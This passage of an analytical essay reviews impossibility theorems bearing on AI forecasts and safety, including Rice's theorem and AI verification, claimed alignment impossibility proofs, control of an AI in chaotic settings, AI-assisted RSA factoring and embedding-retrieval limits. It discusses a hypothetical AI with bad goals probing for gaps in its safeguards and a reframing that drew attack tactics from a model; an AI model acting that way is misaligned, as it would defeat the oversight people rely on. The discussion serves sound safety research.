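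Engineers also build things they can't fully model. Developers train language models without having equations for language or for the brain, and evolution produced brains without any mathematics. Both facts count against the second premise, though neither shows that training will produce AGI.

### Whether people escape the limit

Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic events without preparation, even though nobody can model those events mathematically. They also say the mind is entirely physical. If both claims are true, at least one kind of physical system copes with a complex world without a complete model of it. They would need to explain why only living things can do this.

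In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), Simon presents this difficulty as a dilemma about what "coping" means. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models of storms and stock markets would, people don't cope, because hurricanes kill them and crashes ruin them. If it means getting by with rough, partial models, people do cope, but nothing in the argument prevents a machine from doing the same. In fact, computer models are among the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

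As with P ≠ NP, a limit that applies to everyone doesn't show who is more capable. In the pinball example, a player who can locate the ball to within a millimeter can predict two bounces, and a machine that measures to within a micrometer can predict six. Neither can predict the twentieth bounce, but the machine has a big advantage in anything decided by the fifth bounce.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that the advantages of greater intelligence shrink over longer periods, so people assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence probably helps less where events are chaotic, but thinks their conclusion is unlikely because people are bad at many things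 that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic situations.

### Steering instead of predicting

Readers of the pinball analysis objected that skill differs from prediction. One comment on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* pointed out that Heninger infers a limit on skill from a table with no player. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* wrote that expert players keep the ball where they can still act on it, and that intelligence is about pushing events in an intended direction.

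Frequent corrections can keep a ball on course even when its path cannot be predicted far ahead. Suppose that each bounce multiplies any error by five, and that a player can measure the ball's position to within a millimeter and nudge it back on course after every bounce. The error would grow to 5 millimeters and each nudge would bring it back to 1, so the ball would stay within 5 millimeters of its intended path for a thousand bounces. The same player could predict only two bounces ahead. If she could act only after every third bounce, the error would reach 125 millimeters and she would lose control.

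According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires corrections that arrive before the error has grown too large and that act on the same kinds of things that disturb the system. If the disturbances start with single molecules inside a brain, no outsider can correct them all. Spaceflight is an easier case. Simon mentions NASA's DART mission, which hit an asteroid 7 million miles away to change its path. The spacecraft didn't need perfect aim at launch because it steered itself during the last few hours using pictures from its camera.

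In forecasts of AI risk, chaos is a strong reason to doubt any plan that an AI can't revise once it starts, such as a single remark meant to change events years later. It is a much weaker reason to doubt an AI that keeps observing the world and can change course when something goes wrong. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that the limits are real but wouldn't stop such a system from outsmarting humanity. Whether it could do so depends on how quickly it gets feedback, what it can influence and how well its opponents respond, and chaos theory doesn't settle any of these. Likewise, people trying to control an AI don't need to predict everything it will do if they can notice trouble and intervene in time.

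## Impossibility results about safety

People also cite limit theorems as evidence that AI is dangerous, because some seem to prove that nobody can make a powerful AI safe. Such a theorem usually establishes only that no universal safety test exists or that some of the things we want from AI conflict, and either result is very different from showing that a catastrophe is likely.

### Rice's theorem

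Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about halting in his 1951 doctoral thesis and published the theorem in 1953. He proved that if some programs have a certain property of behavior and others lack it, no checking program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property. The theorem applies only to properties of what a program does. A checker can easily tell, for example, whether a program's text is longer than 100 lines.

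The proof turns any such checker into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a safety checker could read any program and always report correctly whether it will ever send a harmful command, such as one that opens a dam's floodgates. Given a program P and an input, we could write a new program, T, that does two things:

1. Run P on that input, with P cut off from the outside world.
2. If P finishes, send the command to open the floodgates.

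Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it will ever send a certain command. For any program P, we could write a program T that simulates P and, if P halts, sends the command. T sends the command only if P halts, so we could use the checker on T to find out whether P halts. No program can determine that for every P, so the checker can't exist. Replacing T's second step with another action gives the same result for other kinds of behavior.

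An AI is a program, so no program can sort all possible AIs into safe and unsafe without error. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds even if we have a "judge", a program that determines whether any given output is acceptable. Other researchers have applied the same reasoning to containing a superintelligence.

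As with halting, the theorem doesn't apply to a checker that may decline to give a verdict. A safety inspector can reject anything she can't vouch for, including T, without finding out whether P halts.

### Choosing systems that people can check

Engineers can also design a system so that they can prove things about it. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system). In 2009 a team in Australia announced a proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and assumed that the hardware works correctly. Rice's theorem applies to operating systems as much as to AI, but the team needed a proof about only one kernel, which they had designed with the proof in mind.

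Training a large neural network sets billions of weights without recording a reason for any of them, and nobody has written a specification of harmless conversation to check the network against. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some safety properties of networks trained to avoid aircraft collisions, but each network had only 300 hidden units.

This is a serious practical obstacle, but the problem is still decidable. Melo and colleagues point out that one pass through an ordinary network always finishes. If the input has *L* bits, one could in principle try all 2^*L* inputs and run the judge on each output. Trying them all is hopeless in practice, because even an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has around 10³⁰¹ possible values. Rice's theorem can't be used to determine whether a cleverer method would work for a particular network.

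Melo and colleagues propose building the guarantee into the system with a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces anything the judge rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, whatever the network does. The hard part is then writing the judge. A filter can easily keep a probability between 0 and 1, but nobody has a program that recognizes every manipulative or dangerous answer.

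Another option is to limit the autonomy, generality or intelligence of systems that do safety-critical work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a large set of techniques for doing this. Its example is a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver but poses a negligible risk of escaping control, because it isn't general.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion, that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever". According to the paper, people can check a general system at one fixed moment, but no algorithm can ensure that the check still holds as the system changes itself. This conclusion depends mostly on the word "forever" and the assumption that the system modifies itself. A developer can freeze a model and check each new version separately,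 or accept only changes that come with a proof. Either choice slows development, so competition may discourage it, but that is a claim about incentives and needs evidence about companies.

### A 1953 theorem in the news

On October 4, 2026, the Ukrainian news site KV published a story with a headline saying that mathematics had proved absolutely safe AI impossible. The story cites a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* without giving its authors or title. It describes Rice's theorem, which appeared in that journal in 1953, so it seems to present a 73-year-old result as new research.

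The story's other evidence is the traveling salesman problem. It says a computer would take 77 years to solve the problem for 20 cities, which is true only if the computer tries every route. It also warns that six safety settings with ten options each produce a million combinations, but that is a small number for a computer. The story ends more sensibly, noting that developers build effective systems without absolute guarantees.

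InternetUA's September article on Turing made a subtler mistake with Rice's theorem. It concluded that nobody can create an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees its safety. Rice proved that every checker fails on *some* program, but the article took this to mean that every checker fails on every AI. A checker that fails on some programs could still work on most AIs.

Citations can also leave out a careful paper's conclusions. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Rice, along with Melo and colleagues, to argue that proven limits undermine the promise of safe and controllable AI. But Melo and colleagues write that their result doesn't make it impossible to build AI with guaranteed alignment. They take it as a reason to design the guarantee in from the start.

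### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them strictly:

- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- A trusted system is one that some group of people assume to be accurate.
- A human-level system has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

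Let A be an AI that judges whether programs always finish. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, whose input is another program together with a record of A's work on it. If the record is genuine and shows A concluding that the program always finishes, G runs that program on G's own input and returns a different answer. Otherwise G stops at once.

If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it runs only programs that A has correctly approved. But then A can never approve G. If it did, we could give G its own text and the record of that approval, and G would have to give a different answer from the one it gives, which is impossible. So A can't confirm that G always finishes, though anyone who trusts A can prove it in a few lines.

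Lucas's argument failed because people can't know that the machine is consistent. Here, trusting A means assuming that A is accurate, so the person's proof is only as sound as that assumption. A second AI could give the same proof if its developers let it assume the same thing. The theorem therefore doesn't show that people are more capable than machines in general, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they didn't aim to show this.

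The definition of "human-level" matters most, because it requires a system to match people on every problem. A system that outperforms people on everything else fails it because of one program built around the system's own code. Requiring success on nearly every problem instead would avoid this, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. Relaxing accuracy doesn't help, since they prove a similar result for systems whose probabilities only have to be within 25 percentage points of the truth.

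The paper extends the theorem to checking whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state. An accurate and trusted AI inspector must abstain on some program that people can prove harmless. This is a false alarm, which is less dangerous than passing a harmful program. The paper's first version, from 2025, used "safety" for what the later version calls "accuracy", which made it easier to mistake a theorem about wrong answers for one about harm.

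### Advice that attackers can read

AI companies want their models to help people defend themselves without helping attackers. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said instead that they expected a coworker to do this to them, it listed tactics to watch for, which an attacker could get by making the same request.

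To find out whether cleverer advice could avoid this, Mattsson and colleagues model a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI can't tell who is asking. They prove that three things can't all be true, given an attacker who can compute at least as much as the defender and can solve systems of linear equations:

1. In every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
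2. In at least one game, the attacker can't work out his.
3. Both of them can read the advice.

For example, suppose a guard can protect one of two rooms, one holding $2,000 and the other $1,000, and a thief will enter one of them. The guard's best strategy is to protect the richer room two-thirds of the time, because the thief can then expect about $667 from either room. The thief's best strategy is to enter the richer room one-third of the time. A game with two rooms is easy to solve, but when there are thousands of options, the hard part is finding which ones belong in a good strategy. Advice for the defender reveals those options, and the attacker can then find its own strategy by solving a set of linear equations.

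The theorem treats the attacker's knowledge as harm, but in these games a defender who plays her best strategy limits her losses whatever the attacker knows. The guard's expected loss is at most $667 even if the thief has read the same advice. The people at risk are mainly those who don't receive or follow the advice.

Each condition also suggests a way to avoid the result. AI companies already give some of their most powerful models to approved users first, so that the advice isn't public. A model could ask follow-up questions that a real victim could easily answer, though an attacker might invent answers. It could also give advice that is good but not optimal.

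Withholding information can help the defender when the AI knows something that neither side does. In one of the paper's examples, the AI reveals the facts only when they favor the defender, which raises her average score from 0.5 to 0.75, while revealing everything would leave it at 0.5. But silence can hurt the defender in games where the two sides' interests aren't completely opposed. In another example, an AI deters attackers by announcing when a defender is strong. Attackers then take silence as a sign of weakness, and the defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

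This result supports the claim that two goals conflict when an AI can't tell its users apart. The amount of harm depends on how many users are attackers and how quickly defenders act, neither of which the model includes.

### "The Alignment Trap"

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes the much stronger claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao starts with a paradox. We use machine learning because we can't list all the rules for complex behavior, but teaching a model to be safe would take examples that cover all the rules, and producing those examples requires the list. The same reasoning would prove that no model can learn to write grammatical English, because nobody has listed all the rules of English either. Models learn to do so by generalizing, although nothing guarantees that every sentence will be grammatical.

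The soundest argument in the five groups below is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, so it is probably intractable in the worst case. Yao extends this to systems that may make rare errors, but the proof covers only error rates below 2^(−*m*) for an input of *m* bits. Yao says that high-stakes uses need an error rate of about one in a billion, and that this rate is in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system.

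For 29-bit inputs, the theorem covers a standard of one error in a billion, but a computer can test all 537 million inputs. For 100-bit inputs, it covers only error rates below about 10⁻³⁰, so it doesn't apply to that standard. About three billion random tests without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that a system meets the standard, as long as the tests resemble real use.

Yao replies that a capable AI with bad goals would search for the rare cases where its safeguards fail, so good average performance is not very reassuring. That is a good reason to care about the worst case, and so is the risk of human attackers. But Yao's argument assumes that the AI already has bad goals, which the theorem about verification doesn't prove.

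Another of the five arguments is that safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so training will never find one. The proof includes the claim that an arbitrarily small change can make any safe network unsafe. This is false for a network with some safety margin, because the margin changes gradually as the weights change, a fact that also appears in the proof. Yao also sampled 50,000 random policies of a simpler kind and found that 186 of them (0.372 percent) met a safety threshold. The expected number would be zero if safe policies of that kind had zero volume.

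A related calculation assumes that exactly one policy is safe. Four yes-or-no inputs allow 16 situations and 65,536 possible policies, so the safe share is one in 65,536. If only two of the 16 situations are dangerous and any response is safe in the others, a quarter of the policies are safe. Rarity among random policies is also a poor guide to whether training will produce a safe one, because training isn't a random draw. Developers train networks that play chess very well, even though almost no random network can play it.

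### Certifying AGI

*The Relativity of AGI* argues that calling a system an AGI means nothing until someone specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. This is good advice for forecasters, and it also matters for safety, because a model that behaves well on the requests its developers tested may behave badly on those an attacker chooses.

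The paper also calls AGI timelines "category errors". That criticism applies only to forecasts that leave AGI undefined, and a forecaster can answer it by naming a test for AGI. The paper further claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI, but its proof needs a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If the definition requires success on 95 percent of tasks, for example, a task that the system fails has to make up more than 5 percent of the new mix.

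The paper then uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no program can correctly determine, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, and the paper's definition gives each agent limited time. A tester can run an agent on a task until the time runs out and check whether it succeeded. With 10,000 tasks drawn at random from the specified mix, the measured success rate will usually be within one percentage point of the true rate. An estimate like this is enough for most forecasts, though it isn't a proof. It is harder to establish whether the mix resembles the tasks the system will meet after release.

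### Yampolskiy's case for the strongest reading

Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the survey that sorts impossibility results by mechanism, is the best-known advocate of the view that such results point to disaster. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues from evidence in several fields that people can't fully control advanced AI, and notes that nobody has formally established that they can. In a 2024 interview, he compared permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a century at about 99.9 percent.

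His position has one advantage over the corresponding arguments about capability. An AI that proves nine theorems out of ten is very useful, so a proof that it can't be perfect hardly matters. But if a single failure of a superintelligence could be irreversible, people need something close to the perfection that these results rule out. Small risks also accumulate, so a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year becomes a 63 percent chance over a century.

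That calculation is LeCun's formula with years in place of tokens, so it also assumes a constant risk and no corrections. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2 percent. We can't tell from any of the theorems which pattern to expect.

Rice's theorem has also always applied to all software. Software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, contributed to several deaths in the 1980s, while the software in airliners has a very good record. The theorem can't explain this difference, since no universal checker could have vetted either system, but testing, design and the ability to notice faults in time can explain it.

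A forecaster who accepts that no universal test exists needs at least three more premises to conclude that catastrophe is likely: that developers will deploy powerful systems they can't verify, that one of those systems will try to do something terrible, and that nobody will stop it. All three may be true, but the evidence for them comes from how companies behave, how models act and how well monitoring works. A rogue AI would face the same limit on verification, since it would have no universal test for whether a successor shares its goals.

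If a forecaster lowered her estimate of the risk because she was counting on a tool that could certify any AI before release, she should undo that reduction. For most forecasters this is a small change, because few were counting on such a tool.

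## Limits that held, and what the track record can show

People seldom write about limits that hold, so the poor public record of predictions that a theorem will stop AI from doing something useful is not enough reason to ignore such theorems. A 2025 theorem about search systems still applies to every system of the kind it covers, and the encryption that protects most of the internet has so far survived attacks by AI. A fair estimate of how often impossibility claims fail has to include cases like these, and nobody knows how many there are.

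### One list of numbers per document

Many search systems rely on embeddings. A neural network turns each document and each query into a vector, which is a list of *d* numbers. The system scores a document by multiplying its vector by the query's vector, number by number, and adding up the results. It then returns the *k* documents with the highest scores. Searches are fast because the network reads all the documents in advance.

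Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that *d* limits which sets of documents such a system can return. Suppose that it holds *n* documents, that all vectors have length 1, and that for every possible set of *k* documents some query should return exactly that set. Each document in the set must also beat every document outside it by a margin of at least 2γ. Then

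C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different sets of *k* documents. The proof treats queries as points in *d*-dimensional space. Two queries that call for different sets must rank some pair of documents in opposite orders, and the margin forces such queries to be at least 2γ apart. So balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap. They all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d* of them.

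With a margin of γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, a system with a million documents needs at least 12 numbers per document to return any pair, 425 to return any 100 and 3,296 to return any 1,000. Most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000 numbers per document. The result depends on the margin, because with unlimited precision and no margin, roughly 2*k* numbers per document are enough to return any *k* documents from a collection of any size.

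### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Each query has two correct documents. These always come from the same set of 46, which form 1,035 possible pairs, so nearly every pair is the answer to some query.

The best single-vector model put only 18.9 percent of the correct documents in its top 100, while BM25, a keyword-matching method from the 1990s, put 93.6 percent there. But BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent when Weller and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in a smaller version of the test.

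The theorem doesn't explain most of the embedding models' failures. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, 12 numbers per document were enough to return every pair among the 46 people. Models with up to 4,096 numbers per document put at most 54 percent of the correct documents in the top two, even with the other 49,954 documents removed. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026) mentions a study that attributes the failures to differences between LIMIT and the models' training data, and to model scores that don't track relevance well.

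Researchers disagree about how much retraining helps. Weller and colleagues found that training on similar questions barely raised the scores. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work closed much of the gap with such training. But *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) found that single-vector models fit their training queries but did poorly on new ones.

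### How later systems got around it

A multi-vector system stores a vector for each word or word fragment in a document. It scores the document by matching each part of the query to the closest part of the document and adding up the similarities. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, a retrained system of this kind found 99.8 percent of the correct documents for new LIMIT queries.

Agarwal and colleagues studied queries that combine several conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways, such as "blue or green, and cotton or linen". They proved that for one family of these queries, the size of a single vector has to grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while the total size of the multi-vector version grows only polynomially. On a shopping test built from such queries, multi-vector models still did about twice as well as single-vector models after both had been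 retrained. This is better evidence of a real limit than LIMIT, because retraining didn't remove the gap.

Language models offer other ways around the limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once and answered every query correctly, though no company could afford to have a model reread the whole web for each search. In *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity*, Bracher (2026) tested systems in which a language model writes phrases likely to appear in the right document. On the full LIMIT test, the best one put about 96 percent of the correct documents in its top two results. When Bracher added misleading documents with similar wording, the best score was 51 percent.

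Someone who predicted in 2025 that single-vector search would keep missing some combinations of documents was right, but the same prediction about search in general was wrong, because developers could switch methods. The theorem has also influenced research. *OmniEVIE* (2026) cites it as a reason to give each document several vectors, but overstates the result by claiming that no query can rank certain documents first. The theorem limits which sets of documents a query can retrieve, and if all vectors have length 1, a query with the same vector as a document will always rank that document first.

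### Encryption as an assumed limit

An RSA user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can find the primes can read the user's encrypted messages and forge the user's signature. Nobody has proved that finding them is hard, and even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't prove it, because nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard. People trust RSA because experts have looked for a fast way to factor such numbers for decades without finding one.

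In September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs), and factored an 896-bit challenge number called RSA-896. This took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of 30 chips for a year (Eisele 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic 2026) explains why ordinary computers still can't factor 2048-bit numbers, the size now in common use. The standard formula for the number field sieve, the best known method, suggests that a 1024-bit number should take roughly 30 times as much work as RSA-896, and a 2048-bit number roughly 35 billion times as much, or about a trillion GPU-years.

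In November Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys for 1024-bit RSA with less computation. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* ("Four billion queries for one forgery"), says the work cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.5. By the standard formula, adding about 50 bits to a 1024-bit key would offset a reduction of that size in factoring. The US government had stopped allowing 1024-bit keys for new signatures at the end of 2013, so the work slightly weakened the assumption that RSA is hard to break at a key size experts already distrusted, and the assumption still holds for the longer keys people rely on.

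Later that month a rumor spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor any number. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces it to six AI-generated papers from Google, which proved, without relying on unproved assumptions, how long the number field sieve takes. This result is an upper bound on an attacker's work. A proof that RSA is secure would need a lower bound that covers every possible method of attack.

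Newer encryption standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic published four AI-generated papers on these problems on November 30. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one gives new attacks for quantum computers, but these would still need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the standards' security. Two days later, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat (Stone, 2026, *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*).

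The direct attacks have so far produced modest gains. But the main evidence for these assumptions is that human experts have failed to refute them, and this evidence is weaker now that AI has solved problems that human experts had failed to solve for over a century. The exponential-time hypothesis also seemed safe until OpenAI refuted it. Forecasters should therefore trust unproved hardness assumptions somewhat less than in 2024, even those that nobody has broken.

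### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. When his method is applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, doubling *n* multiplies the work by only about seven, so the number of steps grows roughly as *n* to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

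Later researchers lowered the exponent to just above 2.37, according to *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026). Many expected it to reach 2, which is the lowest conceivable value because the answer alone contains *n*² numbers. In October 2026 OpenAI found a method with exponent 9/4, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon gave an independent account of it. On November 24 OpenAI proved in a 111-page paper that no method has a lower exponent, which disappointed those who had expected 2. The limit doesn't depend on any conjecture. A computer has checked part of the proof, as *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains.

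The table shows what the exponents imply for *n* = 10,000 if we ignore constant factors.

| Method | Exponent | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| OpenAI | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| What many hoped for | 2 | 100 million |

This limit does not currently constrain how much computation AI training needs, because developers mostly use the schoolbook method, which suits their chips and is nowhere near the limit. Constant factors can also outweigh the exponent. A method that takes a million times *n*^2.25 steps has an exponent of 9/4, but it beats the schoolbook method only for matrices more than 100 million numbers wide. Those in neural networks are typically thousands or tens of thousands wide.

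Training cost depends more on how many multiplications a developer runs and on the price and efficiency of the chips. Networks tolerate rounding, so developers can save money by using less precise numbers, and they may find designs that need fewer multiplications. The theorem doesn't restrict any of this.

### Which claims people remember

An impossibility theorem that works as intended usually leaves nothing to report. The blog post *what good are impossibility results* quotes Lynch's remark that the most obvious use of such results is to show people when to stop trying to improve an algorithm, and nobody keeps a list of the projects that engineers sensibly never started. Failed predictions that AI will never do something attract more attention, especially if AI does it the next year.

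Remembering failures more often than successes can badly distort a track record. Suppose 100 predictions based on theorems have come due and 20 were wrong. If people remember all the failures but only one success in ten, their list will have 20 failures and 8 successes, a failure rate of 71 percent. If they remember half of the successes, the rate will appear to be 33 percent. Without knowing how many successes are missing, we can't recover the true rate of 20 percent.

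A single success refutes a prediction that machines will never do something, but no amount of waiting confirms it. The failure rate among "never" predictions that events have settled is therefore 100 percent, however good the predictors were.

### Failed optimism

Optimists have made many failed predictions too. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music of real aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the developers of backpropagation, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them.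 Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* that Hinton has since admitted his prediction about the job was mistaken.

Minsky and Papert's guess about multilayer networks and Dean and Naibo's expectations for mathematics are among the pessimists' failed predictions. But one side's failures didn't make the other side right. Simon and Newell were badly wrong about when computers would win at chess, but anyone who concluded from their failure that computers would never win was also wrong.

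Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined such predictions systematically in a 2014 paper. They sorted the predictions by type of claim (such as a date or a consequence of AI) and by method (such as a causal model, a philosophical argument or expert judgment). In a database of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, experts disagreed widely, and their dates resembled those of non-experts and of earlier failed predictions. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

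The paper also includes five case studies. In one, the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, thought that ten scientists could make significant progress on the field's central problems in one summer. They were experts with a plausible plan but no experience of how hard the problems were. In another, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did better in the 1960s by pointing to specific weaknesses in the AI programs of the day. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that explicit models are more reliable than expert judgment and that almost everyone should be less certain.

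Their database has its own selection bias. People who expect human-level AI in 300 years may never publish a date, because they have less reason to do so than people who expect it in 20.

### Scoring recent forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on world politics, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecaster would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. Progress was also faster than Todd's own figures implied when he estimated, in March 2025, what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends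 continued.

Other reviews of past forecasts are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an earlier survey of 352 AI researchers against six years of progress on 32 milestones and judged their forecasts about right overall.

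These results are compatible because they cover different periods and questions. They also provide less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. If AI progress speeds up unexpectedly, hundreds of forecasts will be too slow for the same reason, so together they are closer to one observation than to hundreds. Todd's scoring is a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume slow progress, but it is weak evidence about impossibility arguments because most of the forecasters he scored weren't relying on theorems.

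### No-go theorems in physics

Physicists have a longer record with impossibility proofs. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out hidden variables, which are unobserved facts that would fix the result of every measurement on a particle in advance. Quantum mechanics predicts only the probabilities of those results, and for decades many physicists believed von Neumann had shown that no theory could do better.

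The proof assumes that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average is the sum of their averages, even when hidden variables fix every value. John Bell explained in a 1966 paper why this is unreasonable. A particle's spin along any direction always measures +1 or −1 in suitable units. In quantum mechanics, the sum of the spins along two perpendicular directions equals √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring that sum gives about +1.41 or −1.41. But two such spin values can add up only to −2, 0 or 2, so the assumption rules out hidden variables almost by itself. Measuring the sum requires a different experiment from measuring either part, so there is no reason to expect the results to add up. David Bohm had published a working theory with hidden variables in 1952.

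The philosopher Jeffrey Bub has argued that von Neumann meant to rule out only a narrower kind of theory. If Bub is right, von Neumann's readers made the mistake. Bell also proved a more careful theorem in 1964. Roughly, hidden variables can't reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics unless distant particles can influence each other instantly, as they do in Bohm's theory. Experiments have since confirmed those predictions, and Bell's limit has held.

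Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, notes that such theorems have stopped whole research programs and argues that scientists have often drawn the wrong lessons from them. A no-go theorem shows that a goal conflicts with a set of assumptions. Researchers can respond by giving up the goal, giving up a physical assumption, or changing the mathematics in which they state the problem. Dardashti illustrates this with supersymmetry. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time can't combine with other symmetries of particles in any interesting way. Physicists got around the theorem in the 1970s by using a different kind of algebra. This showed only that supersymmetry was possible, and no experiment has yet found the particles it predicts.

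Other limits in physics have held completely. *no go theorems* (2013) gives the impossibility of perpetual-motion machines and faster-than-light communication as examples. These limits are reliable because physicists have tested the bridging premise as well as the mathematics. Every engine tests the laws of thermodynamics, whereas nobody had tested von Neumann's assumption about how hidden values add up.

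### Whether there is a base rate

Nobody can give a defensible figure for how often impossibility arguments about AI fail. There is no complete list of them, "never" predictions can't be confirmed, and many of the known failures come from the same burst of progress since 2022. The figure also depends on what one counts. The theorem about embeddings counts as a success if the claim is about single-vector search, but as a failure if it is about search in general. Von Neumann's proof is also hard to classify, because the mathematics is valid but the conclusion drawn from it is famously wrong.

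Researchers could build a proper record by collecting every prediction that cites a limit theorem in a chosen set of journals and news outlets during one year. They would write down the capability, standard and date that each one implies, and score them all later. They would have to leave out predictions without a date, which would probably remove most of the best-known ones. The resulting failure rate would cover predictions specific enough to test, but might not apply to the vaguer ones that get most of the attention.

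## From theorem to probability: rules and worked examples

Without a base rate, a forecaster has to judge each impossibility argument separately. She can start by asking about the proof, what else the argument would rule out, and how easily developers could change the problem. Her answers won't be precise, but she can turn them into rough probabilities and see which answers matter.

### Is the proof right?

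The claimed proof that AGI is intractable failed because a symbol changed meaning partway through, so proofs of this kind need checking. Small mistakes are common even in excellent journals. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main results of 50 recent papers into Lean. Seven were false as printed, mostly because the paper had left out a trivial assumption. One fails when a certain quantity equals 1, because the bound contains the logarithm of that quantity, which is then zero. Adding the missing assumptions fixed the statements.

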